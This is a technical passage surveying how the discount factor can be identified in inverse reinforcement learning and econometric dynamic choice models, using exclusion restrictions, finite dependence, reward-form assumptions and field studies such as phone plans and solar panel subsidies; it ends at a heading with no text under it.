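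The standard is also severe. Under the same distance, the 2024 paper proves that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, even when γ is right. An agent whose rewards are tiny compared with its noise chooses almost at random whichever way those rewards point, so a very small error in measuring its choices can reverse the inferred reward. Every finite sample contains errors of that size. The theorem on discount factors is therefore good evidence that a nearly correct γ does not by itself guarantee an accurate inference, but it is not evidence that assuming 0.95 when the true value is 0.94 usually ruins the inference.

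### A discount factor below the true one can help

Although a wrong discount factor can do much harm, an IRL algorithm does not always do best with the true one. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) trained two IRL algorithms on demonstrations from an expert with γ = 0.99 and found that both matched the expert better when they used a lower value.

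The proposed explanation is overfitting. A learner with a long horizon can explain the same few demonstrations with many different plans, and these plans differ in what to do in states the expert never visited. A shorter horizon leaves fewer plans to choose from.

Xu and colleagues measure the learner's loss by taking the policy it ends up with, evaluating it under the expert's true reward and true γ, and comparing it with the expert's own policy in the state where the gap is widest. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

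loss ≤ [2R / (1 − γ̂)²] × √( log(nM / 2δ) / 2N ) + R(γ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ̂)].

R is the largest possible reward, n the number of states and N the number of demonstrated state–action pairs. M is the number of policies that could be optimal at the learner's discount factor γ̂. The term with the square root is the error from having few demonstrations. It shrinks as N grows and rises steeply with γ̂. The other term is the error from planning with too short a horizon, and it falls to zero when γ̂ reaches γ. The γ̂ that best balances the two errors can be below γ.

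The bound is a very weak guarantee. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. Even with M = 1, which makes the bound as tight as possible, its minimum for 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs and δ = 0.05 is 99.3, at a γ̂ of about 0.26. With 10,000 pairs, the minimum is 93.3, at a γ̂ of about 0.93. The formula still suggests that the best γ̂ should rise with the amount of data.

The proof also has a gap. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues apply McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on how far a function of many independent samples strays from its average, and derive an error threshold that grows with √N, whereas the error in their theorem shrinks with √N. The inequality would give the theorem's version only if each sample's influence shrank in proportion to 1/N, but they hold it constant.

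The claim about overfitting needs a restriction on rewards too. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at γ̂ = 0, and at least n(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ as γ̂ approaches 1 in a k-action environment they constructed. The count at zero is right only if the researcher fixes in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. With unrestricted rewards, every policy is optimal for some reward at every discount factor, so lowering γ̂ would not rule any out. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

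### The experiments

The case for a shorter horizon therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of small grid, all with nine actions per state and a 10 per cent chance of a random move:

| Task | States | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 in each of 4 random goal states |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 in each of 6 random goal states |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 objects, depending on colour |
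| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

They adapted two algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum entropy IRL, and ran each on 10 random environments per task. The maximum entropy version has no discount factor, so they varied the number of periods it looks ahead, with 20 as the true value. They scored each learnt policy by the number of states in which its action differed from the expert's.

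To pick γ̂, they used cross-validation, which tests a model on data it has not seen:

1. Put 80 per cent of the demonstrated pairs in a training set and 20 per cent in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 candidate discount factors at random between 0 and the true γ.
3. For each candidate, learn a reward from the training set and compute the best policy for it.
4. Keep the candidate whose policy disagrees with the expert in the fewest validation states.

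In all four tasks, with both algorithms and at every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the expert's. With limited data, the number of errors typically fell as the horizon lengthened, then climbed sharply. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing it with an oracle that could check against the expert's action in every state, and clearly better than using the true γ.

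As the amount of data grew, the best γ̂ started high, fell, then rose again, whereas the bound suggests it would only rise. Xu and colleagues explain that when demonstrations are very scarce, looking far ahead helps the algorithm guess sensible actions in states near the ones it has seen, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting. The advantage of a much shorter horizon was greatest with a moderate amount of data.

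Some features of the design favour short horizons. The candidates all lie below the expert's true γ, so the procedure could not choose a higher value, and a researcher who did not know the true γ could not set that limit. The adapted linear programme treats a state without a demonstration as having no future, which may distort long plans more than short ones. In the two Gridworld tasks, all goals give the same reward, so an expert with almost any positive γ would head for the nearest one, and a learner loses little by assuming a low γ. A task in which the expert passes up a small nearby reward for a large distant one would be a harder test.

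### The agent's discount factor and the learner's

Skalse and Abate's theorem is compatible with the experiments because the agent's γ describes its preferences, while the learner's γ̂ is a setting of an algorithm, like the amount of smoothing in a statistical fit. The best setting depends on how much data there is and how the result will be used.

Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data and ask whether the learnt reward is close to the true one. Xu and colleagues start from limited data and ask whether the learner acts like the expert in the same environment. A learner can act like the expert even when its learnt reward is far from the true one. In the waiting example, the researcher who assumed γ̂ = 0.9 predicted the one-period choice perfectly but got the later reward wrong (2.22 instead of 4).

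A discount factor chosen by cross-validation therefore does not measure the expert's patience. In the experiments, the expert's γ was 0.99, but the selected values were lower because they reduced overfitting. Treating them as estimates of γ would make the expert seem less patient than it was.

A learnt reward also depends on the discount factor assumed when estimating it, so if the discount factor is corrected, the reward has to be estimated again. Suppose the researcher in the waiting example discovers that the agent's γ is really 0.5 and corrects it, but keeps the old estimate of 2.22 for L. The predicted frequency of waiting drops from 73 to 53 per cent, and the model no longer fits even the original choice.

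### Replacing the discounted sum with an average

Another response is to drop the discount factor γ from the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) assumes instead that the expert maximises its long-run average reward per period.

Averaging reward over an endless future still makes an extreme assumption about patience. The average does not depend on when a reward arrives, so the expert is in effect infinitely patient, and the rewards it receives in any finite stretch of time make no difference. This assumption may suit a machine that runs continuously or an expert trained to maximise a long-run rate, but it does not suit an agent that gives up later rewards because it cannot bear to wait.

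Suppose the waiting choice repeats forever. Taking the small reward earns 1 and brings the next choice one period later. Waiting earns L one period later and brings the next choice one period after that, an average of L/2 per period. A perfect optimiser with γ = 0.35 and L = 2.5 always takes the small reward, because doing so gives a total discounted reward of about 1.54, compared with about 1.00 for always waiting. A researcher who assumes that the agent maximises its average reward would have to conclude that L is at most 2.

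## Comparing situations that differ only in their futures

In the waiting example, the researcher observed one choice frequency and could not separate the discount factor γ from the later reward L. Varying the delay supplies more equations. Suppose the researcher can watch the agent start one, two or three periods away from L. Each time, the agent either takes a small reward s at once or commits itself to waiting, which pays nothing until L arrives. The researcher no longer knows that s is 1. With n periods to wait, the log-odds of waiting (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities) are

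l(n) = γⁿL − s.

An agent with γ = 0.5, L = 4 and s = 1 behaves like this:

| Periods until L | Agent waits | Log-odds l(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

Subtracting one log-odds from the next removes s, and dividing one difference by the other removes L:

γ = [l(3) − l(2)] / [l(2) − l(1)] = (−0.5 − 0) / (0 − 1) = 0.5.

The researcher can then work out that L is 4 and s is 1. Two delays would not be enough, because there are three unknowns: γ, L and s. An agent with γ = 0.8, L = 6.25 and s = 4 behaves the same as this one at delays of one and two periods, but differs at three, where it waits 31 per cent of the time.

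The researcher does not need to know how noisy the agent's choices are, because a common noise level cancels in the ratio. A constant penalty for each period of waiting does not change the estimate of γ either, although it makes L and s harder to interpret. But the rewards must be the same at every delay. If the small reward is really 1.2 when L is three periods away, l(3) becomes −0.7 and the formula gives a γ of 0.7.

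The agent must also be unable to change its mind. If it can take the small reward in any later period, waiting keeps that option open, and the agent waits 73.1, 53.9 and 47.2 per cent of the time. The formula would then give a discount factor of 0.32.

The estimate is also imprecise because it is a ratio of small differences. With 100 repetitions at each delay, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for γ runs from −0.25 to 1.25, which includes every possible value of γ. With 10,000 repetitions at each delay, it runs from 0.43 to 0.57.

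### When a new starting point helps

Cao and colleagues' theorem still applies to all three starting points together. If the small reward can differ between them, an agent with γ = 0.8 and L = 4 fits the table exactly, with small rewards of 2.2, 2.56 and about 2.55. Each new starting point adds one choice frequency but also at least one unknown reward. The researcher could infer γ only by assuming that the three small rewards were equal.

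A new starting point can therefore help in two ways. It can reveal choices the researcher has not yet seen, which matters when the record is short or the agent is a perfect optimiser that never visits some states. It can also put the agent in a situation with the same immediate reward as another. If the researcher already knows a softmax agent's whole policy, a new starting point reveals no new choices and can help only in the second way.

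Even when two situations offer the same rewards, a perfect optimiser's choices may not reveal its discount factor. If the agent would wait one period for L rather than take s immediately, but would not wait three, the researcher learns that γL ≥ s ≥ γ³L. Every γ between 0 and 1 satisfies this for some L.

If two situations give the same immediate reward but lead to different futures, any difference in the agent's behaviour between them must come from its concern for the future. Econometricians call the assumption that the immediate rewards are the same an exclusion restriction, because some variable that affects the future is excluded from the current reward.

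Abbring and Daljord give an example from American prescription drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until their total drug spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full price up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future won't change her purchases until she reaches $2,510, but one who plans ahead may cut back earlier because each purchase brings her closer to paying the full price. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug is worth as much to her when she has spent $1,000 as when she has spent $2,400. This may be wrong if people who have spent more are also sicker, so researchers would want to compare patients with similar health.

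In another example, drivers collecting loyalty points at petrol stations buy more often as they get closer to a reward, although the points they already hold do not change what a tank of petrol is worth today.

### Magnac and Thesmar's condition

Magnac and Thesmar proved in their Proposition 4 that a restriction of a different kind can identify γ. They worked with what they called the current value of an action. This compares two plans:

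- take the action now, take the reference action next period, then choose optimally;
- take the reference action both now and next period, then choose optimally.

The current value U is the difference in value between these plans. For a softmax agent, the log-odds of action a against the reference action a₀ in state x are

log[π(a | x) / π(a₀ | x)] = Uₐ(x) + γ × (difference in expected m next period),

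where m = −log π(a₀ | ·) is the amount by which a state's value exceeds the Q of the reference action there. It is large in states where the agent rarely picks the reference action. The "difference" compares what the agent can expect after a with what it can expect after a₀. The researcher can calculate it from choice frequencies and transition probabilities.

Suppose U is the same in two states. Subtracting one equation from the other removes U and leaves a linear equation in γ. This equation has exactly one solution unless the coefficient of γ is zero. Magnac and Thesmar's rank condition excludes that case.

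It is hard to know when two current values are equal, because U includes both the immediate reward and the discounted value of everything that follows the second period, which depends on γ and on the rewards in other states. A researcher may have good reason to think that a drug is equally useful at two levels of spending, but it is much harder to judge whether two artificial plans differ in value by the same amount in both cases. Abbring and Daljord argue that few natural experiments would change the future without also changing U.

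Applied researchers have sometimes overlooked this distinction. In a 2016 study of where people choose to live, Bayer and colleagues assumed that a neighbourhood's past amenities help residents predict its future but do not affect how much they enjoy living there now. They cited Magnac and Thesmar as showing that such a variable identifies the model. But this assumption concerns immediate rewards, and Abbring and Daljord show that it can leave more than one discount factor consistent with the data.

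### An equation with only the discount factor unknown

Abbring and Daljord start from the assumption that researchers actually want to make, that action a has the same immediate reward in states x and y. They set the reference action's reward to zero in every state. As the van example showed, the value function then follows from γ and the observed choices. In matrix form it is

V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m,

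where P₀ is the table of transition probabilities under the reference action. Write Pₐ(x) for the row of probabilities of the next state when the agent takes a in x. The log-odds of a in x are r(x, a) + γ[Pₐ(x) − P₀(x)]V. Subtracting the same expression for y removes the reward and gives

log[π(a | x) / π(a₀ | x)] − log[π(a | y) / π(a₀ | y)] = γ D (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m,

with D = [Pₐ(x) − P₀(x)] − [Pₐ(y) − P₀(y)].

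The left-hand side is the observed difference between how much the agent favours a over the reference action a₀ in x and how much it does so in y. On the right, γ is how much the agent cares about the next period. D describes how much more the choice between a and a₀ changes the next state in x than in y. The remaining factor, (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m, is the value of each possible next state.

That last factor contains γ too, because the value of the next state depends on the periods after it. Written out, it is

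m + γP₀m + γ²P₀²m + …

Magnac and Thesmar's equation has only the first term of this series, because the other terms cancel when current values are equal. Abbring and Daljord keep the whole series, so their equation is no longer linear in γ. But γ is still the only unknown, so anyone with the choice and transition probabilities can plot the right-hand side against γ and see where it equals the left-hand side.

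The full version also allows the two actions to be different, or the immediate rewards to differ by a known amount instead of being equal. The reference action's reward need not be zero, but it must be constant or vary in a known way. This is a substantive assumption, because a wrong choice of that reward can change the estimate of γ.

### How many discount factors remain

An exclusion restriction can leave more than one possible discount factor. In a three-state example, Abbring and Daljord assume that an action has the same reward in two states. The agent takes it 50 per cent of the time in one and 49 per cent in the other, so the left-hand side of the equation is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 solve it.

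The right-hand side is zero at γ = 0, rises to about 0.07 near γ = 0.75, then falls. At γ = 0.34, the two futures differ in value by about 0.12, but the agent gives the difference little weight. At γ = 0.95, the agent gives the future almost full weight, but the difference is only about 0.04, so the product of γ and the difference is the same. The immediate reward that fits the data is about 0.08 in both states if γ = 0.34 and about 0.28 in both if γ = 0.95, so both discount factors satisfy the restriction. Magnac and Thesmar's equation gives a third value of γ, 0.31, for the same data.

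Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 1 covers the general case. It assumes that the exclusion restriction holds and that either the left-hand side is nonzero or the first term of the series, γDm, is nonzero for positive γ. The identified set of discount factors is then discrete, meaning that a gap separates each value from the others. Only finitely many of these values lie below any fixed limit less than 1, such as 0.99.

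The proof uses the fact that the right-hand side is a power series in γ that converges for γ below 1. Under the theorem's conditions, the difference between the two sides is not constant, so its zeros cannot accumulate at any point inside the region where the series converges. The theorem does not exclude infinitely many solutions approaching 1, but a later result described by Hao and colleagues does. There are at most as many solutions as states, because multiplying the equation by the determinant of I − γP₀ turns it into a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states.

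Sometimes there is only one solution. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, a woman chooses each period whether to work, and her experience has three levels:

| Experience | Reward for working | She works |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | −0.5 | 44% |
| Learning | −0.5 | 56% |
| Seasoned | 0.5 | 71% |

Working raises her experience by one level with probability 0.75, unless she is seasoned. Not working lowers it by one level with probability 0.5, unless she is a novice. Her true γ is 0.8. The exclusion restriction is that a novice and a learner get the same immediate reward from working.

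The learner still works more often. She has a good chance of reaching the well-paid level next period, and she has experience to lose if she stays at home. Both motives grow stronger the more she cares about the future, so the right-hand side rises steadily with γ and equals the observed response only at γ = 0.80. More generally, the equation has at most one solution if the series D(m + γP₀m + γ²P₀²m + …) has at least one nonzero term and all its nonzero terms have the same sign. A researcher can check this condition before estimating γ. Magnac and Thesmar's equation would fit these data only with a γ of about 2, because the value of experience lasts beyond the second period and the current values are not equal.

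### Choices that erase the past

Uniqueness is easier to guarantee when the reference action soon erases the effect of earlier choices. In the van example, replacing the van leaves the firm with a new one next period, however old the current van is. Suppose that vans have three ages. The firm keeps a new van 90 per cent of the time, a middle-aged one 80 per cent and an old one 50 per cent. The researcher assumes that new and middle-aged vans run equally well, so keeping either gives the same immediate reward.

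The log-odds of keeping are log 9 for a new van and log 4 for a middle-aged one, a difference of 0.81. Keeping a new van leaves the firm with a middle-aged one, while keeping a middle-aged van leaves it with an old one. The Q of replacing is the same at every age, so the difference in value between a middle-aged and an old van is the difference in m, which is log(0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92. The equation becomes 0.81 = 0.92γ, so γ is about 0.89.

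This property is called finite dependence. Suppose an agent takes either a or a₀ now, then takes a₀ for the next ρ periods. If the probabilities of the states it may be in afterwards do not depend on the first choice, all later terms of the series cancel, and Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 2 allows at most ρ discount factors. The van firm has ρ = 1, as has the manager in Rust's bus-engine study, and in such cases the plain exclusion restriction and Magnac and Thesmar's condition coincide. Problems that end when the agent takes the reference action work the same way. If the waiting agent may change its mind, for instance, the correct calculation is

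γ = [l(3) − l(2)] / [m(2) − m(1)] = −0.269 / −0.539 = 0.5,

where m(n) is minus the logarithm of the probability of taking the small reward n periods from L.

A unique answer can still be wrong if the assumption behind it is false. If a middle-aged van really earns the firm 0.2 less than a new one, γ is 0.67, not 0.89. The futures also have to differ in a way that matters to the agent. A firm that can enter and leave a market at no cost can maximise its profit one period at a time, so its discount factor can't be inferred from its entries and exits.

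In *Identification of Time Preferences*, Schneider shows that random variation in the chance that an agent will lose its freedom to choose can point identify γ without fixing the reward of any action. Suppose the two-age van firm learns that, with probability 0.5, a rule will force it to replace its van next period, and only then. A new van then loses half its advantage over an old one, and the log-odds of keeping the present van rise by 0.5 × 1.61γ. The researcher knows the 1.61 from choices the firm made when it was free, and so can calculate γ from the size of the rise. This works only if the rule doesn't change what the firm earns today and the firm knows the probability.

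### The last period

A known end date provides another comparison. In the last period the future no longer matters, so a softmax agent's log-odds reveal the difference in immediate rewards. If rewards do not change over time, the agent faces the same immediate rewards one period earlier but has another period ahead, so the difference in behaviour between the two periods reveals γ.

Suppose the van firm in the two-age example will close after period T, when its van will be worthless. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards found earlier, it keeps an old van 81 per cent of the time in the last period but only 41 per cent in the period before. The log-odds of keeping it are 1.45 and −0.36, a difference of 1.81. In the last period a new van is worth 2.01 more than an old one, which the researcher can calculate from how often the firm replaces each. Dividing 1.81 by 2.01 gives the discount factor, 0.90.

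Magnac and Thesmar point out that the end date does not identify γ by itself, because rewards in the last period may differ from those before it. The argument works only if we also assume that they are equal, which is an exclusion restriction with time as the excluded variable. In a problem with no end date whose state does not record time, assuming that rewards stay the same does not help identify γ, because the agent's behaviour does not change over time either.

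For a problem that ends in period T, Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 3 shows that there are at most T − t solutions for the discount factor, where t is the period of the earlier of the two situations being compared. There is therefore at most one solution when the comparison uses the last two periods, but there may be as many as ten when it starts ten periods before the end. The theorem again requires a difference in either behaviour or the immediate future.

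The assumption of equal rewards is especially doubtful near an end. A firm about to close may stop maintaining its vans, and an employee about to retire may enjoy work more or less than before. The agent also has to know that the end is coming. A firm that closes unexpectedly behaves in its last period as if it had a future, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that γ is zero.

### Restrictions that data can refute

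The model can fit any behaviour if rewards are unrestricted, but it can fail under an exclusion restriction. For example, the two-age van firm keeps a new van much more often than an old one. Keeping leads to an old van in both cases, so the futures are the same. If keeping also had the same immediate reward at both ages, the firm would keep new and old vans equally often. It does not, so the assumption of equal rewards is false for every γ.

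In the waiting example, suppose the small reward is really 1.6 at a delay of three periods. The formula then gives a γ of 1.1, which is impossible for an agent whose γ lies between 0 and 1, so the researcher knows that something is wrong. But if the small reward is 1.2, the formula gives 0.7, which looks reasonable. The data can therefore refute a false exclusion restriction only if it implies a discount factor outside the allowed range. Otherwise, the researcher has to justify the assumption of equal rewards from knowledge of the situation.

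Many estimation methods can also conceal a failure, because they search only for values of γ between 0 and 1 and report the best one they find. Abbring and Daljord recommend solving the equation without restricting γ to that range, then testing whether the solution falls within it.

A small change in behaviour can leave the equation with no solutions where it had several. In the example with solutions at 0.34 and 0.95, the agent takes the action 49 per cent of the time in the second state. If it took the action 48 per cent of the time, no discount factor would fit. A researcher would need roughly 10,000 observations in that state to tell the two frequencies apart with any confidence.

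Combining several exclusion restrictions can eliminate false solutions. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, while another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They conjecture that restrictions usually share only one solution, because each restriction's equation uses different choice probabilities. They then add sampling noise so slight that the choice probabilities are unchanged to two decimal places. The solutions move to 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value satisfies both exactly. Choosing the value that comes closest could lead the researcher to the wrong region. Abbring and Daljord therefore prefer to report every value that comes close enough, which here gives two intervals, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

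*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) uses pairs of exclusion restrictions to study agents with present bias.

### Mobile phone plans

Song Yao and colleagues measured discounting among customers of a Chinese mobile phone company in *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*. The customers at first paid a fixed price per minute. In November 2004 the company offered a randomly selected group a plan with a monthly fee, an allowance of free minutes and a charge for each minute beyond the allowance. Unused minutes expired at the end of the month.

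Under the old plan, a call today did not affect the price of a call tomorrow, so customers' usage showed how much they valued calls. Under the new plan, each minute used early in the month left fewer free minutes for later, so usage showed how they traded present calls against future ones. Their usage in the last few days of the month was further evidence of how much they valued calls, because the allowance was about to reset.

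Yao and colleagues divided January 2005 into five periods of six days. Customers used fewer minutes as they approached their allowance, but their use stayed steady after they passed it. This is evidence that they planned ahead, since someone who ignored the future would not slow down while calls were still free. The customers' estimated weekly discount factor was 0.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. At that estimate, they valued a minute at the start of the month about as much as a minute and a half at the end.

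Researchers usually assume a weekly discount factor of around 0.995. With that value, the model fitted 29 per cent worse and underestimated customers' sensitivity to price by 16 per cent. Pricing based on it would have missed 76 per cent of the potential increase in revenue. In simulations with a true γ of 0.9, Yao and colleagues recovered the discount factor when the data included both choices that affected the future and choices that didn't. When they removed the choices that didn't, the estimate was no longer statistically significant, and one simulation failed to converge.

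The comparison depends on a call being worth the same in both situations. The company chose at random whom to offer the plan, but customers decided whether to accept it, so those who switched may have been unusual. Comparing their behaviour before and after the switch makes this less of a problem. A more serious problem is that the model assumes calls have the same average value to a customer throughout the month. If people had more reason to call early in January, they would have used up their minutes early, and the model would have produced estimates that overstated their impatience. Detailed records covered only that month, so the study could not check whether the pattern recurred.

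Few people discount money a year away as heavily as a weekly factor of 0.90 implies. The estimate is better evidence of how these customers managed their minutes within a month than of their patience in general. Estimates that Yao and colleagues collected from other studies average 0.98 when converted to weekly factors, with a standard deviation of 0.032. A weekly factor of 0.98 compounds to about 0.35 over a year.

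### Solar panels

De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, studied the decision to install solar panels, which has much longer consequences. A government encouraged households to install them by paying for the electricity the panels would produce in later years, instead of contributing to the purchase price. An earlier version, *Subsidies and Myopia in Technology Adoption*, describes how these payments changed on dates announced in advance. Households that bought before such a date could therefore expect different payments from those that bought after it. If the immediate cost and benefit of buying were the same, the change in demand shows how much weight households gave to the future payments.

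De Groote and Verboven found that many households installed solar panels but heavily discounted the future benefits. Hao and colleagues list the study among those with estimates below the conventional range. De Groote and Verboven conclude that a subsidy on the purchase price would have achieved the same adoption at a much lower cost to the government.

A payment of 100 a year for 20 years, starting now, is worth about 1,520 at a yearly discount factor of 0.97 but only about 640 at 0.85. If the government's factor is 0.97 and households' is 0.85, the government could instead offer households 640 at once. They would be just as willing to buy, and the government would save more than half the cost.

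The comparison works only if immediate rewards do not jump on the same dates as the subsidies. Installers might raise their prices when customers rush to meet a deadline, but researchers can adjust for this if they observe prices. Publicity about the deadline is harder to measure. It might persuade people who had never thought about solar panels to buy them, which would make the response to the subsidy look larger than it was and households seem more patient than they are. If households doubted that the government would keep paying for so many years, they would seem less patient than they are.

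## Restricting the form of the reward function

An exclusion restriction assumes that the rewards in two particular situations are equal. A researcher who cannot find such a pair can restrict the whole reward function instead, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state, follows a formula with a few unknown coefficients, or never rises with age. Some of these restrictions narrow down γ, but one of the most common does not, even when there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

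### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many IRL methods assume that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. For a softmax agent with reward r(s), every state and action then supplies one equation:

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| + 1 unknowns: |S| rewards, |S| values and γ. Two actions give too few equations to determine the unknowns, but three actions and at least two states give more equations than unknowns, so we might expect a single solution.

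It does not. Suppose a busker plays each day in square A or square B. Every evening he picks tomorrow's square, or lets a coin decide. That makes six equations and five unknowns. Wherever he is today, he picks A 50.6 per cent of the time, the coin 30.7 per cent and B 18.6 per cent. The log ratio of A to B is 1, and it equals γ[V(A) − V(B)]. Today's square does not affect his later options, so the two values differ only by the difference in takings, and

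γ[r(A) − r(B)] = 1.

The coin adds nothing new, because its value is halfway between the other two. A busker with γ = 0.5 who earns 2 more in A behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.8 who earns 1.25 more.

The same thing happens in every problem of this kind that has no end date. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another in the same state removes r(s) and V(s), and leaves

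log[π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = γ Σₛ′ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a′)] V(s′).

The discount factor appears only as a multiplier of V, so halving γ and doubling V leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. If γ fits the behaviour with reward r(s), any other factor γ̂ between 0 and 1 fits it with reward r(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s), which also depends on the state alone. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state therefore rules out only γ = 0, and not even that if the agent picks every action equally often. To narrow down γ further, the researcher needs to know something about the size of the rewards. If the busker's takings are known to differ by 2, his γ is 0.5.

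State-only rewards are more useful to a researcher who already knows γ. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied which properties of a Markov decision process allow the reward to be recovered, and Cao and colleagues generalised their results to a necessary and sufficient condition. For a softmax agent with an infinite horizon, we can derive the condition from the freedom to choose V. The behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if constants are the only functions h(s) whose expected value next period does not depend on the agent's current action. Otherwise, some differences in reward between states cannot be recovered. For example, if day follows night whatever the agent does, we cannot tell from its choices whether it prefers days to nights.

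Another approach is to look for a simple reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors on the sparsity and rank of the reward to choose among the rewards that fit a policy at a given γ. Preferring simple rewards would not identify the busker's γ, however, because if we set his takings in B to zero, every positive γ fits his behaviour with a reward that has one non-zero entry.

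### Rewards that follow a formula

Econometricians more often write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a machine's age or a product's price:

r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θ_d f_d(s, a).

Komarova and colleagues studied when choices identify γ and the coefficients θ together. As Hao and colleagues describe the method, fixing γ turns the model into a set of linear equations in θ. If no θ solves them all, that γ is ruled out. With 100 states and 4 actions, a formula with 10 coefficients places 390 restrictions on the 400 rewards, which is usually far more than the method needs. The busker example shows that a surplus of restrictions isn't always enough, since his two coefficients also leave more than the count requires.

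The firm whose van has three ages, which it keeps 90, 80 and 50 per cent of the time, shows what a formula can do. With the reward for replacing at zero, the rewards that fit are

- r(keep, new) = 2.20 + 0.69γ
- r(keep, middle-aged) = 1.39 + 1.61γ
- r(keep, old) = 0 + 1.61γ

So the reward for keeping falls by 0.81 − 0.92γ from new to middle-aged, and by 1.39 from middle-aged to old. Now suppose that the reward is a constant minus a running cost, and number the ages 0, 1 and 2. The constant, the size of the cost and γ are three unknowns in three equations. The solution depends on how the researcher thinks costs grow:

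| Running cost is proportional to | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| age | −0.63 |
| age squared | 0.38 |
| age cubed | 0.67 |
| nothing until the van is old, then a fixed amount | 0.89 |

The data rule out the first formula, because fitting it would require a negative γ. The other three reproduce the firm's behaviour perfectly. A researcher who assumes a squared cost will conclude that the firm is impatient, while one who assumes a cubed cost will conclude that it is more patient. The main objection to parametric identification is that the estimate of γ comes partly from the curvature the researcher assumed.

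### The bus engines

A formula for the reward function may identify γ in principle but leave it poorly determined in practice. The best-known case is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a fleet of city buses. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. Rust assumed that operating costs were a simple function of mileage since the last replacement, and estimated the coefficients by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the observed decisions most probable. The likelihood barely changed with γ, so the data gave little basis for preferring one discount factor to another.

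The reason is that a difference in costs can offset a difference in patience, as it did for the van firm. A flexible enough cost function would let a far-sighted manager and a short-sighted one behave identically, and with a simple one their replacement patterns differ only slightly.

When replacements are rare, the discount factor γ can have only a slight effect on how often the firm replaces new vans. Suppose the firm's costs are proportional to age, and it replaces old vans 4 per cent of the time and middle-aged ones 2 per cent. It then replaces new vans 0.99 per cent of the time if γ is 0, 0.53 per cent if γ is 0.9 and 0.50 per cent if γ is 0.99. One or two thousand decisions about new vans would be enough to distinguish a firm with γ = 0 from one with γ = 0.99. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.99 would take about 200,000, even for a researcher who knew the other two frequencies exactly.

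A flat likelihood is a practical reason for fixing γ in advance, but it doesn't make the chosen value correct.

### Shape restrictions

Economic theory rarely implies that costs grow with the cube of age, but it may imply that an older van is never cheaper to run. Hao and colleagues study weaker restrictions like the second. For the van firm, this restriction means that 0.81 − 0.92γ cannot be negative, so γ is at most 0.89. All three answers from the formulas lie in the interval from 0 to 0.89.

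A shape restriction can also rule out no values of γ, or all of them. If costs accelerate with age, the first fall in reward must be no larger than the second, which is true here for every γ. If costs rise ever more slowly, the first fall must be at least as large as the second, which is not true here for any γ from 0 to 1.

The general result assumes that the researcher knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the noise. The restrictions, which can be equalities or inequalities, must be linear in the rewards. Together with the choice data, they must also determine every reward once γ is given, which the researcher can check from the data. Determining the rewards takes |S| equalities, one for each state. Each further equality gives a polynomial in γ of degree at most |S|, and the possible discount factors are the common roots of these polynomials in [0, 1). The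 value γ = 1 is always a common root but is not allowed, so at most |S| − 1 values remain. If there are exactly |S| equalities and some inequalities, the identified set consists of intervals.

The theorem requires that the polynomials not be zero everywhere. A companion result by Hao and colleagues keeps this condition but drops the requirement that the restrictions determine every reward. State-only rewards violate the condition on the polynomials because, although they give many equalities, every positive γ satisfies them.

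Equalities can come from theory. If a firm's variable profit is proportional to the size of its market and its fixed cost is constant, its profit must rise by the same amount from market size 1 to 2 as from 2 to 3. If the cost of entering a market doesn't depend on demand, the difference in reward between an incumbent and a new entrant must be the same whether demand is high or low. In a simulated entry model with a true γ of 0.95, Hao and colleagues found that either kind of equality alone recovered γ exactly. Inequalities such as monotonicity and concavity together narrowed it to between 0.939 and 0.972. These calculations use exact choice probabilities, so they don't show how precisely γ could be estimated from real data.

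### Corn and soybeans in Iowa

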